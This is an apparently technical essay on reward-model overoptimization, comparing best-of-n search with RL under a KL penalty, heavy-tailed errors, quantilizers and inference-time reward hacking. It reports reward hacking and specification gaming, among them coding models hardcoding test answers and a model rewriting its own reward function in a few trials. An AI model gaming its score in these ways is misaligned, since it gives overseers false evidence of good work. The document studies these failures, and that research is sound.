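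Let $\kappa_n$ be the average of the highest of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is about 1.03 for 4 draws, 1.77 for 16 and 2.51 for 100. If the true values and the errors are independent and normally distributed, Hu and Tang's formula for the winner's average overstatement becomes

$$\text{overstatement} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{error})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{true value}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{error})} \times \text{sd}(\text{proxy}) \times \kappa_n .$$

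The first factor is the share of the differences in score that comes from error. A better proxy reduces it, which is how Hu and Tang's larger test sets worked. More candidates increase $\kappa_n$, though slowly.

### How far best-of-$n$ moves from the base policy

To compare search with training, researchers need some measure of how much optimization each has done. The usual choice is the KL divergence from the base policy $\pi_0$ to the optimized policy $\pi$:

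$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right].$$

The KL divergence of the optimized policy from the original policy is the average, over answers from the optimized policy, of the logarithm of how much more probable each answer has become. With natural logarithms, an answer that has become 100 times as probable counts as $\log 100 \approx 4.6$ nats in that average.

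Best-of-$n$, as the distillation example showed, multiplies the probability of an answer by about $nF^{n-1}$, where $F$ is the fraction of the base policy's answers that score lower. The logarithm of that factor is $\log n + (n-1)\log F$. For the winner, $F$ is distributed like the largest of $n$ random numbers between 0 and 1, and the average of its logarithm is $-1/n$. So

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

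This gives about 3.6 nats for $n = 100$ and 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$. Researchers used the formula as an exact result for years, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. In the paper's simplest counterexample, the base policy has two possible outputs, each with probability one half. Best-of-$n$ can at most double the probability of the better output, so the true distance never exceeds $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. The formula is accurate when $n$ draws are unlikely to include the same answer twice, which is normal for long texts.

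### Noise that slows progress without reversing it

Suppose that the true value $V$ of an answer and the error $X$ in its score are independent standard normal variables, and that the proxy is $U = V + X$. Then $U$ has standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$, and the best of 100 answers gets an average proxy score of $1.414 \times 2.51 \approx 3.55$. Since $V$ and $X$ vary equally, each accounts for half of that score on average, so the true value is about 1.77. Other values of $n$ work the same way:

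| $n$ | Distance (nats) | Proxy score | True value | True value with a perfect proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

The noise removes about 29% of the possible gain at every level of search. As search increases, the gap between score and true value keeps growing, but the true value never falls.

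A trained policy does much the same. In RL, developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the base policy, so training maximizes $\mathbb{E}[R] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \| \pi_0)$, where $R$ is the reward model's score and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Beirami and colleagues give the well-known exact solution:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}.$$

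Applying this to the noise example, with $\beta$ set so that the policy also moves 3.6 nats, gives an average proxy score of 3.80 and a true value of 1.90. The ideal trained policy does slightly better than the search, but half of its score is still error. (Real RL runs fall short of this ideal. Gao and colleagues found that they used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ did.) Ordinary noise therefore gives little reason to prefer either kind of optimization.

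Loops that compare new candidates with a current version are an exception. Hu and Tang consider a case in which every proposed rewrite is equally bad, and worse than the current version. Noise will sometimes make a rewrite look better, and the loop will adopt it. If the loop uses fresh test questions each time, real performance drifts down even though every accepted change scores as a gain. Such declines appeared in their exploratory runs but not in the preregistered ones. They also found that, after the first round, only 4% to 39% of proposed rewrites were real improvements.

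### What does reverse it

For stronger selection to make things worse, the average true value has to rise with the proxy score and then fall. Normally distributed values with independent normal errors can't produce this, because the average true value is then a straight-line function of the score. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) found that the true value still grows without limit when the errors are correlated with it, if the true value varies more than the error. The correlation between proxy and true value among the top-scoring options still shrinks to zero, so a developer who looked only at those options might wrongly conclude that the optimization had stopped working.

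A small number of bad outputs with high scores is enough to cause a reversal. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers. Two are common, with probability 0.49 each. Their true values are 0.9 and 0.6, and the proxy ranks them correctly, at 0.62 and 0.48. The third has probability 0.02 and a true value of only 0.4, but the proxy gives it 0.64. Best-of-$n$ then produces these averages:

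| $n$ | Proxy score | True value | Share of answers that are the bad one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 2% |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 8% |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 33% |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 87% |

A little selection helps because the search mostly chooses between the two common answers, which the proxy ranks correctly. With 20 candidates, the result is already slightly worse than with no selection, but the proxy score doesn't indicate a problem.

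Errors can also cause a reversal without favouring bad answers on average. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes an example in which true values are standard normal. The proxy is exact except on ordinary answers, those with true values between −1 and 1, where its errors are normal with standard deviation 2. An extremely high score then usually belongs to an ordinary answer with a lucky error, because such errors are more common than outstanding answers.

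If a developer accepts only answers with a proxy score above 1, their average true value is about 0.74. Raising the cutoff to 3 reduces it to about 0.34. As the cutoff keeps rising, the average eventually rises slowly towards 1, because the better ordinary answers need less luck to pass. Kwa and colleagues say the average returns to 0, the value for the base policy, but this appears to be a mistake. Their main point still holds, because true value can't grow without limit here, as it would if the errors were independent of it.

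### Heavy-tailed errors

How often extreme errors occur matters as much as the average size of the errors. A distribution is light-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks at least exponentially fast as $x$ grows, as it does for the normal distribution. It is heavy-tailed if that probability shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Human heights are light-tailed, while losses from floods and market crashes are usually closer to heavy-tailed.

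Suppose the errors in the noise example follow a Student $t$ distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed case, and are still independent of the true value. The average true value of an answer is about 1.0 when its proxy score is between 3 and 4. At a score of 10, which is roughly what the best of 1,000 answers gets, it is about 0.4, and at a score of 100 it is 0.04. A good answer may have a true value of 2 or 3, so a score of 100 must come almost entirely from error and carries almost no information about quality. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves more generally that the tail of the error determines whether extreme optimization is useful, useless or harmful.

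This can be worse when error and quality are dependent. In an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, the largest errors tend to occur on the worst options, and the average true value falls to the lowest possible level instead of returning to the base policy's average. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the errors have a lighter, though still heavy, tail.

The KL penalty can also fail when the base policy's proxy scores are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policies then get an arbitrarily high average proxy score while staying arbitrarily close to the base policy. One such policy gives answers that score above a very high threshold $t$ a total probability of $c/t$. These answers add at least about $c$ to the average score. The KL divergence from the base policy is roughly $c/t$ times the logarithm of the factor by which their probability increased. For a heavy-tailed distribution,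 that logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence goes to zero as $t$ rises. The policy behaves normally nearly all the time and occasionally produces an answer with an extremely high score, and its true value may be no higher than the base policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. If the proxy's errors are instead light-tailed and independent of true value, weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit.

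Best-of-$n$ cannot follow this construction, because it multiplies the probability of any answer by at most $n$. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, the reward under best-of-$n$ grows no faster than a power of $\log n$, and concludes that best-of-$n$ avoids the severe form of catastrophic Goodhart. This bound limits how high the proxy can go for a given $n$, but a search with a large $n$ will still mostly find large errors.

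Kwa and colleagues also tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with two open reward models, and 16,000 texts from a chat model with one of them, the 7-billion-parameter Starling. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They then used an optimizer built to find adversarial prompts to search for sequences with unusually high Starling scores. The best sequence was so improbable under the chat model that a policy using it in 1% of its answers would diverge from that model by more than 13 nats, while raising its average score by less than 0.03.

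This evidence suggests that heavy tails are not the main cause of overoptimization today, though the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts. Gao and colleagues still saw the trusted score rise and then fall under both best-of-$n$ and RL. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the errors depend on true value, since policies that seek out high errors may trigger features of the reward model that people dislike.

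### One exploit under both kinds of optimization

We can compare the two kinds of optimization using the exploit from the distillation example. The base policy writes it in one of every 1,000 answers, and the reward model scores it above everything else.

Best-of-100 returns the exploit 9.5% of the time, as before, and best-of-1,000 returns it 63% of the time. How far the exploit outscores the other answers makes no difference, because the search uses only the ranking.

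For RL with a KL penalty, the size of the exploit's lead strongly affects how often the policy writes it. Assume for simplicity that all the other answers score about the same, and let $A$ be the exploit's advantage over them. By the formula above, training multiplies the odds of the exploit by $e^{A/\beta}$. With an advantage of 0.7 and a penalty of 0.1 per nat, $A/\beta$ is 7 and the factor is about 1,097. The odds rise from 1:999 to about 1.1:1, so the trained policy writes the exploit in 52% of its answers, drawing only one sample for each. Best-of-$n$ would need about 740 candidates to return the exploit as often.

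| $A/\beta$ | Exploit rate of the RL policy | Candidates needed for the same rate with best-of-$n$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 3 |
| 3 | 2% | 20 |
| 5 | 13% | 140 |
| 7 | 52% | 740 |
| 9 | 89% | 2,200 |

So RL can be much safer than search against an exploit with a small lead. In the example with three answers, the bad answer scores only 0.02 more than the best one. RL with a penalty of 0.1 would choose it about 4% of the time, compared with 87% for best-of-100. But the exploit rate rises steeply with the lead, and a developer who halves the penalty doubles the ratio. (These figures describe the policy that training would reach if it solved the problem exactly. A real run has to come across the exploit before it can reinforce it, and one that samples few answers to each prompt may never do so.)

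KL divergence doesn't predict these rates well. The RL policy with a ratio of 7 is about 2.9 nats from the base policy, less than the 3.6 of best-of-100, yet it produces the exploit more than five times as often. The RL policy has shifted probability toward a single answer, whereas best-of-100 spreads the shift over all the high-scoring ones. Gao and colleagues similarly warn against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimization across methods.

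Whether a system is direct or amortized predicts the exploit rate even less well. A policy that imitates the base policy writes the exploit 0.1% of the time, one that imitates best-of-100 writes it 9.5% of the time, and the RL policy writes it 52% of the time. All three are amortized, but they differ in how much selection on the proxy went into their weights. Selection at run time adds to the effect of training. If a developer draws four answers from the RL policy and returns the one that the same reward model scores highest, the user gets the exploit about 95% of the time.

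## The argument that trained policies exploit proxies less

The RL policy in the last example wrote the exploit in 52% of its answers without once running the reward model. That is awkward for a well-known argument in AI safety, which holds that a policy with no access to the score when it acts will exploit the score's flaws less than a search would. Millidge makes the argument in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work. He doesn't number his steps, but they amount to four premises:

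1. A trained policy does not consult the proxy at run time.
2. Its outputs stay near the ones that training made likely.
3. Training gave exploits little probability.
4. More computing at run time adds no further pressure on the proxy.

If all four are true, a trained policy seldom produces exploits, even with more compute at run time. A search lacks this protection because it scores its candidates with the proxy and may return one unlike any it has returned before. With more compute, it finds more of the proxy's errors.

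The argument depends heavily on Millidge's view that extra computation in training only makes an amortized optimizer a more exact model of its data. On this view, if unsafe answers have low probability in the data, larger networks and better training should make the system safer. The remaining danger is misgeneralization, in which the network gives a dangerous answer more probability than the data justify. Millidge contrasts amortized optimization with tree search and AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans using every computable model of its environment. He also expects amortized systems to show fewer sudden jumps in ability, and concludes that they are probably much safer overall.

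Staying close to the training data keeps strange exploits out of a model's answers, but it also keeps out good answers that nobody has come close to writing, as one of his own examples shows. Suppose someone asks a language model trained on text up to 2022 for a textbook from 2100 on how to make advanced AI safe. The data contain no such book, so a perfect model of the data would give it no probability. The model would write what people in 2022 might imagine the book to contain, and a larger model would only imitate those people better.

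### What reward does to a policy

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that reward is not what a trained agent optimizes. His argument was about policy-gradient RL, in which training directly raises the probability of actions that earned reward. For example, a person might watch a robot and press a button to reward it whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each reward strengthens whatever the network was computing just before, which probably had to do with rubbish and bins. If the robot later finds out that the button produces the reward, it still has no particular reason to grab the button, since training never strengthened any computation about buttons.

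Turner rejects the objection that training must produce agents that pursue reward because it selects for high reward. He argues that the same reasoning would imply that evolution, which selected for genetic fitness, produced animals whose goal is genetic fitness, and it did not. Selection for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies reward. If the exit of a maze is the only red object in it, an agent that heads for the exit and an agent that heads for red things earn the same reward.

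If Turner is right, a trained policy does not aim to raise the reward model's score, so it won't look for new ways to fool it. But he has since stressed that this implies little about exploits. He separates reward optimization, such as a system overwriting the code that computes its reward, from specification gaming, such as a coding model writing the expected test answers into its program instead of solving the problem. His 2022 argument concerned only reward optimization, and he thinks specification gaming is common in recent language models. A policy can learn to hardcode test answers as a habit, without aiming for reward, so trained policies could often exploit their proxies even if Turner's argument is correct.

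For the narrower claim, Turner cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude, step by step, to rewrite its own reward function. Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. But he now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022. The robot had never computed anything about buttons, whereas a language model has read about reward before RL begins. It may already be reasoning about its score when it earns a reward, and training could strengthen that reasoning. He still predicts that ordinary RL won't produce reward optimization by itself.

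Others reject the claim for most systems that matter. The LessWrong question *when is reward ever the optimization target* contrasts Turner's view with that of gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, who argues that reward is the target for a broad range of RL algorithms. Critics especially object that Turner's argument leaves out methods like AlphaZero's, in which the policy learns from a search. Millidge partly agrees. He told Turner that model-free policies don't maximize reward directly but AlphaGo-style systems do, and that he expects most of the danger to come from the latter.

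Turner answered that he would call such a system reward-driven only if most of its optimization came from the search, and that AlphaZero was still extremely good without search. The ratings from Ruoss and colleagues' tournament count against that reply, because the full engine was rated far enough above its better network that it would be expected to win about 94% of the points.

### Searching for whatever an evaluator rates highest

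Turner and Garrett Baker made a separate case against building agents whose goal is a high rating. They imagine a mother who wants her son to work hard at school and has two (impossible) ways to change him. She can make him care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would rate as working hard.

At first, the boy studies regardless of whether he cares about his mother's ratings or about work. But if he cares about ratings, he learns more about her judgment as he gets cleverer. He discovers, for instance, that she has a crush on the gym teacher and rates a plan slightly higher if it takes him near the gym. Eventually he finds a sequence of scribbles and head movements that would make her give a rating of ten million. If he cares about work, he never looks for such a sequence.

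Turner and Baker object to an agent that searches for the plans an evaluator rates highest, since a wide enough search will include the plans that fool the evaluator. They do not object to using a flawed evaluator in training. A pupil, for example, can come to care about history because of marks that were often unfair. Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train an evaluator that is secure against an equally intelligent agent, and about 90% confident even if the evaluator is moderately smarter than the agent.

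This argument depends heavily on how wide the search is. Turner imagines choosing among three research projects while feeling grumpy about one of them. He may well choose wrongly, but he doesn't expect the mistake to kill him. The errors in his ratings are small because a sensible person would propose any of the three, whereas the best-rated of all possible plans could be anything.

### Imitation, and policies that write their own data

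Millidge's premises hold best for imitation. Suppose a developer trains a policy on answers that people wrote for customers. Those people never saw the reward model, so their answers exploit it only by accident. A policy that copies them faithfully produces exploits at the same low rate, and a larger network or a longer training run brings the policy's rate closer to the rate in the human answers.

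In RL, the policy writes its own training data, and the reward model decides which of those answers become more common. An idealized training step looks like this:

$$\pi_{k+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_k(y \mid x)\, e^{\eta R(x,y)},$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. If an exploit scores $A$ more than the other answers, each step multiplies its odds by $e^{\eta A}$. Take $A = 1$ and $\eta = 0.1$. An exploit that starts at one answer in 1,000 reaches half of all answers after 69 steps and 99.9% after 138. Nothing in the rule slows this down as the policy moves away from where it started, which is why developers add a KL penalty.

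Training can reinforce an exploit only after it has been sampled, but a training run gives it many chances to appear. If the run samples a million answers, an exploit that occurs once in 100,000 answers will turn up about ten times. A user who receives the best of 1,000 answers has only about a 1% chance of getting it. What the policy learns on one prompt also carries over to others, so a long RL run can pick up exploits that a modest search would nearly always miss.

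A LessWrong reader raised a general version of this objection with Millidge. The reader argued that a developer with unlimited compute who was training an agent by RL would produce more data instead of modelling a fixed dataset ever more exactly. All outcomes would then enter the data unless something in the exploration ruled them out, and the policy would learn the same unwanted solutions that a search finds. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove the bad outcomes from the data, which the reader suspected would be as hard as removing them from a search.

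The objection needs a small correction. Bad outcomes in the data aren't enough, because a policy that imitated everything would produce each outcome only as often as it occurred. The training score also has to favour them, as a flawed proxy does. Real training also never explores everything, and Turner notes that an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. RL mostly finds exploits that the policy already produces occasionally, or that are close to something it produces. It can miss an exploit that takes twenty consecutive unusual steps and earns no reward until the last one. With those limits, the objection seems right to me about the mechanism, so we can't assume that exploits are improbable for a policy trained by RL on a flawed score.

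Another reader, who objected that anything can be described as modelling a distribution, drew a safety lesson from this. Imitation would be enough if someone had a dataset showing exactly how a superintelligent AI should behave, but nobody has one, so turning the problem into one about data doesn't solve it. A third person replied that Millidge's account can't be empty, because it implies that the textbook from 2100 is out of reach.

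That reply works when the policy models a fixed collection of human writing, because modelling the data restricts what the policy does. It doesn't work for RL, where the policy models the base policy's distribution reweighted by the proxy. A perfect model of that distribution produces exploits at exactly the rate the reweighting gives them.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Millidge also thinks that people could use scaling laws, the regular curves that relate a network's error to its size and the amount of data, to predict how an amortized system will behave on unfamiliar inputs. One reader asked why these laws would apply. Scaling laws describe errors on new examples of the same kind as the training examples. Larger networks will presumably make fewer mistakes on unfamiliar inputs too, but we can't say how many fewer because nobody can list all the unfamiliar inputs.

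The doubt is serious because a policy that behaves terribly on one prompt in 10,000 has almost the same average error as one that never does. Millidge is probably right that networks can't generalize accurately far from their training data, but that doesn't make them cautious there. On a strange input, a network may fail to find a clever exploit and still do something harmful.

Trained policies do have an advantage over search, though a narrower one than Millidge claims. Some errors in a reward model affect only a single prompt. For example, the model might overrate any answer that names a certain drug, but only on one question about a rare disease. A search on that question can find the error because it runs the reward model on that question. A policy that never saw the question in training could not have learned the error. Trained policies lose this advantage when an error affects many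 prompts, such as a preference for long answers, because they can learn it on some prompts and apply it to the rest.

### More computing at run time

A policy that answers in one pass can't use extra computing, so the premise that extra computing adds no pressure is true of it by construction. But developers now often let a model reason at length, call tools or write several answers for a program to choose from. Millidge described step-by-step reasoning as a very basic form of direct optimization, and one of his readers thought it likely that people would build the search outside the network, in programs that call a language model repeatedly. The premise then describes one component of the system. (A network may also run a search internally, as the Sokoban agent seems to, and Millidge gives this as a reason why people might overestimate the safety of amortized systems.)

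When the proxy isn't used at run time, longer reasoning doesn't select outputs by their proxy score, so the experiments on reasoning effort belong with those on trained policies. A model that learned to favor what the proxy scores highly may still do so more thoroughly when it reasons for longer.

### How far selection can shift probability

"Near what training made likely" is too vague to compare policies with searches. A better measure is the largest factor by which a method raises the probability of any set $S$ of outputs, compared with the base policy:

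$$t(x) = \max_{S}\; \frac{\pi(S \mid x)}{\pi_0(S \mid x)}.$$

If $t$ is 100, something the base policy does once in a million answers happens at most once in 10,000. A bound on KL divergence doesn't guarantee this, because KL divergence is an average, and the catastrophic case that Kwa and colleagues constructed relies on that.

#### Best-of-n

Best-of-$n$ can return an answer from $S$ only if at least one of the $n$ draws is in $S$. Each draw is in $S$ with probability $\pi_0(S \mid x)$, so the probability that at least one is in $S$ is at most $n\,\pi_0(S \mid x)$. Hence $t \le n$. This bound holds for any reward model, even an adversarial one.

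Beirami and colleagues give an exact formula from which the same cap follows. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that the base policy's answer scores no higher than $y$, and $F^{-}(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. Then

$$\pi_n(y \mid x) = F(y)^n - F^{-}(y)^n.$$

If no two answers tie, $F(y) - F^{-}(y)$ equals $\pi_0(y \mid x)$. The difference of powers then factors into $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ times a sum of $n$ terms, each at most 1.

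In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024), Mroueh connects this cap to the KL divergence. He uses the Rényi divergences, a family of measures with an adjustable order $\alpha$. At order 1 the measure is the KL divergence, and higher orders give more weight to the outputs whose probability rose most. For best-of-$n$, the divergence of order $\alpha$ is at most

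$$\frac{1}{\alpha - 1}\,\log\!\left(\frac{n^{\alpha}}{\alpha(n-1)+1}\right).$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, this becomes the familiar $\log n - (n-1)/n$. As $\alpha$ goes to infinity, it approaches $\log n$, the logarithm of the cap. For $n = 100$ the two values are 3.6 and 4.6 nats. The bound on the worst case is always within one nat of the bound on the average, which is unusually close for an optimization method.

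The cap limits only increases in probability. Best-of-100 multiplies the probability of a middling answer, one that outscores half the others, by about $100 \times 0.5^{99}$, which is practically zero. If the reward model underrates a good answer, best-of-$n$ can end up almost never returning it.

#### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which sets the cap deliberately. It starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the trades a human trader might make, and ranks the actions by the proxy. It keeps the highest-ranked actions that together hold a fraction $q$ of the probability, then samples from them in proportion to their base probabilities. With $q = 0.1$, each kept action becomes ten times as probable and the others become impossible, so $t = 1/q$.

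Taylor worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from AI. Her abstract, in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), describes an agent with the task of winning money on the stock market and no regard for whether it causes a crash. The cap helps because it carries over to costs that nobody has written down. For any cost $c$ that is never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[c].$$

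At $q = 0.1$, as MIRI explains, a quantilizer's expected cost is at most ten times that of the base distribution. If ordinary trades do $50 of damage to other people on average, the quantilizer's trades do at most $500 on average, even if the designer doesn't know what the damage consists of. An agent that picks the most profitable trade has no such limit.

Taylor also proved that quantilizing maximizes the expected proxy score when no action may become more than $t$ times as probable as in the base distribution. The best policy gives the top-scoring actions exactly $t$ times their base probability and all others none. This is a quantilizer with $q = 1/t$, and imitation is the case $q = 1$. Ryan Carey explains the result in *when to use quantilization*.

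A comment under *explained simply quantilizers* calls this theorem the important part of the work, since keeping a policy close to a safe one is already common in RL. The theorem applies when designers can name a safe policy but know only that the hidden cost is never negative.

Best-of-$n$ comes close to this optimum. With normally distributed scores, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ averages 2.67 standard deviations above the base policy's mean, and best-of-100, which has the same cap, averages 2.51. The base policy writes the exploit in 0.1% of its answers, the quantilizer in 10%, and best-of-100 in 9.5%.

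#### RL

The exact solution for RL with a KL penalty multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to $e^{R/\beta}$. If the scores for a prompt span a range $W$, the factor can't exceed $e^{W/\beta}$. With a range of 1 and a penalty of 0.1 per nat, this limit is about 22,000. Halving the penalty squares the limit, to about 485 million. Without a penalty, the factor isn't fixed, because each further training step multiplies the odds of the highest-scoring answers again.

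| Method | Largest increase in probability | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect imitation of the base policy | 1 | 1 |
| Quantilizer | $1/q$ | 100 for $q = 0.01$ |
| Best-of-$n$ | $n$ | 100 for $n = 100$ |
| RL with a KL penalty | $e^{W/\beta}$ | 22,000 for $W = 1$, $\beta = 0.1$ |
| RL without a penalty | No fixed limit | |
| Search over all possible outputs | No fixed limit | |

### Why search can be the safer choice

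Millidge argues that trained policies are safer than search. The caps suggest that search is safer when it draws its candidates from a sound base policy and the trained policy was trained with RL on the same proxy.

Suppose the base policy writes some harmful exploit once in a million answers, and the reward model scores it 1 point above everything else. Best-of-100 returns it at most once in 10,000 answers. The exact solution to RL with a penalty of 0.1 produces it in about 2% of answers, and with a penalty of 0.05 in 99.8%. Without a penalty, the rate approaches 100%, provided the exploit appears in training. A run that samples a million answers from something like the base policy has a 63% chance of producing it at least once.

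If the aim is to stay near known behaviour, best-of-$n$ also gives a guarantee on unfamiliar prompts that an RL policy can't. The factor-$n$ cap holds separately for every prompt, because the program draws its candidates from the base policy for that prompt. Beirami and colleagues point out that in practice developers can solve the penalized RL problem only on average over a set of prompts. A small average divergence on those prompts doesn't limit what the policy does on a new one.

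However, the guarantee depends on how rarely the base policy produces the exploit. If the exploit appears in 5% of the base policy's answers, best-of-100 returns it 99.4% of the time. The cap also applies to each answer separately, so a company that serves a million answers, each with a one in 10,000 chance of an exploit, should expect about a hundred exploits. That may be acceptable for padded essays but not for actions that could cause a disaster. If RL on the same reward model has already shaped the base policy, the cap limits only the additional shift.

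Turner raises a similar objection to quantilizers, asking what the base distribution and the threshold should be. For a task like making diamonds on an enormous scale, plans drawn at random almost never work, and the few that score well may include building a dangerous AI to do the job. A base distribution of human behaviour is much safer, but it contains few plans for things that people don't know how to do. The rarer suitable answers are under the base policy, the larger $n$ or $1/q$ must be, and the less protection the cap gives.

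### Open-ended search

Much of the search that worries Millidge and Turner can select repeatedly, building each round of candidates from the winners of the last, rather than drawing a fixed number from a base policy. If a program picks the best of ten at every step, the cap grows tenfold each time and reaches $10^8$ after eight steps. Even decoding methods for language models do this on a small scale. Beirami and colleagues discuss a version of best-of-$n$ that chooses among candidates block by block as the text grows, and that reaches similar combinations of reward and KL divergence with about a tenth of the $n$. The cap for the whole text is $n$ raised to the number of blocks, which for long texts is too large to be a useful limit.

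Other searches have no base policy. A solver considers every rota its constraints allow, and an optimizer that edits text towards a high score may end at a string that no language model would write, like those that Kwa and colleagues' adversarial search found. Millidge's ranking holds for these searches. A policy that imitates people will be safer than they are, and even an RL policy must come across an exploit before it can learn it.

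AlphaZero's tree search differs from best-of-$n$, even though its policy network suggests the moves. With enough passes, the search tries every move to which that network gives any probability, so a move that the policy network would choose once in 1,000 games can become the one the engine plays every time. This is the reason to search in chess, but if the value network is badly wrong, that move may be one that the value network merely overrates.

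## Searching against an imperfect score at run time

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested best-of-$n$ on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths problems. A small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, wrote up to 512 answers to each problem. The accuracy of the top-scoring answer peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% as the number of answers grew to 512.

Accuracy fell much more steeply on BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks outside mathematics, from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%. A larger pool contains at least as many correct answers as a smaller one, so the reward model must have been scoring wrong answers above correct ones.

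One of those wrong answers is to a problem about three people's laundry. It is long and has numbered steps, but it halves the wrong person's load and gets 50 pounds instead of 100. The reward model ranked it first of 1,000 answers. On another problem, about hamsters and guinea pigs, the reward model ranked a short, correct answer 976th.

### How many times the curve can turn

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, set out to prove that the true score can't do anything more complicated than this rise and fall. They replace each answer's proxy score with its rank $u$ among the base policy's answers, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Best-of-$n$ returns an answer of rank $u$ with density $n u^{n-1}$, which piles up near 1 as $n$ grows. If $r(u)$ is the average true score of answers at rank $u$, the user gets on average

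$$f(n) = \int_0^1 r(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du .$$

Their theorem covers best-of-$n$ and other methods in which more search steadily moves probability towards higher ranks. It requires the true score to be bounded, and it concludes that $f$ either moves in one direction or turns exactly once. That leaves four regimes, which depend on how true quality changes with rank at the two ends of the scale:

| Regime | Among the lowest-ranked answers, true quality | Among the highest-ranked answers, true quality |
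|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Rises with rank | Rises with rank |
| Reward hacking | Rises | Falls |
| Reward grokking (worse, then better) | Falls | Rises |
| Immediate decline | Falls | Falls |

Their worked example is a case of reward hacking. The best answers sit at about the 92nd percentile of the proxy, and the answers with the highest proxy scores are worthless. On a scale where the best possible answer scores 1, a single answer averages 0.19. Choosing the answer with the highest proxy score raises the average to 0.68 when there are 12 to choose from, but the average falls to 0.27 with 100 and 0.03 with 1,000.

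The theorem is too strong as stated. Take $r(u) = u - u^5 + 0.5u^{50}$, which meets all its conditions. Here true quality rises, dips near the top, and recovers among the very highest ranks. The average true score is then 0.34 for one answer, 0.40 for the best of 3, 0.30 for the best of 20 and 0.37 for the best of 100, so it turns twice. The conclusion does hold if $r$ itself turns at most once. That is a reasonable guess for a reward model that works up to some point and then stops working, but someone has to check it. (The single turn can also come before $n = 1$, in which case a second candidate already hurts.)

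If there is one peak, a developer can look for it. HedgeTune, the algorithm that Khalaf and colleagues propose, starts from a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores. It computes how the average true score would change if $n$ went up slightly, and searches for the $n$ at which the change is zero:

$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1 + n \ln u)\, u^{n-1}\, du = 0 .$$

The factor $1 + n\ln u$ is positive for ranks above $e^{-1/n}$ and negative below. Increasing $n$ therefore moves probability from answers below that rank to answers above it, and the search should stop when this no longer raises the expected true score. In the worked example, that happens at $n \approx 12.5$. HedgeTune needs true scores, though only once, and Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from a stronger model that would be too expensive to run on every answer. If the curve of expected true score against $n$ has more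 than one turning point, the algorithm could just as easily return a minimum as a maximum.

### A planner that searches at every step

Best-of-$n$ for a chatbot makes one choice per prompt. A robot that plans has to choose again many times a second, each time from wherever its last choice left it. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, measured what that does, using a common planning method called Model Predictive Path Integral control (MPPI). It starts from a cloned policy, one trained to copy recorded behaviour, and works as follows:

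1. The cloned policy proposes a sequence of actions for the next 20 time steps.
2. The program makes 256 copies of the sequence and adds random noise to each.
3. It simulates all 256 and adds up the scores that a reward model gives along the way. Call the total for sequence $i$ its learned return, $\hat J_i$.
4. It gives each sequence a weight proportional to $e^{\hat J_i/\lambda}$ and takes the weighted average of the sequences.
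5. The robot performs the first action of that average, and the program starts again from the new position.

The temperature $\lambda$ sets how hard the program searches. When it is very high, all 256 sequences count equally and the scores don't matter. When it is close to zero, the best-scoring sequence gets all the weight, which is best-of-256. The weights follow the formula for the exact solution to RL with a KL penalty, with $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$, but the program recomputes them in each situation. Bakshi and Bose call $\lambda = 3$ gentle search and $\lambda = 0.01$ hard search.

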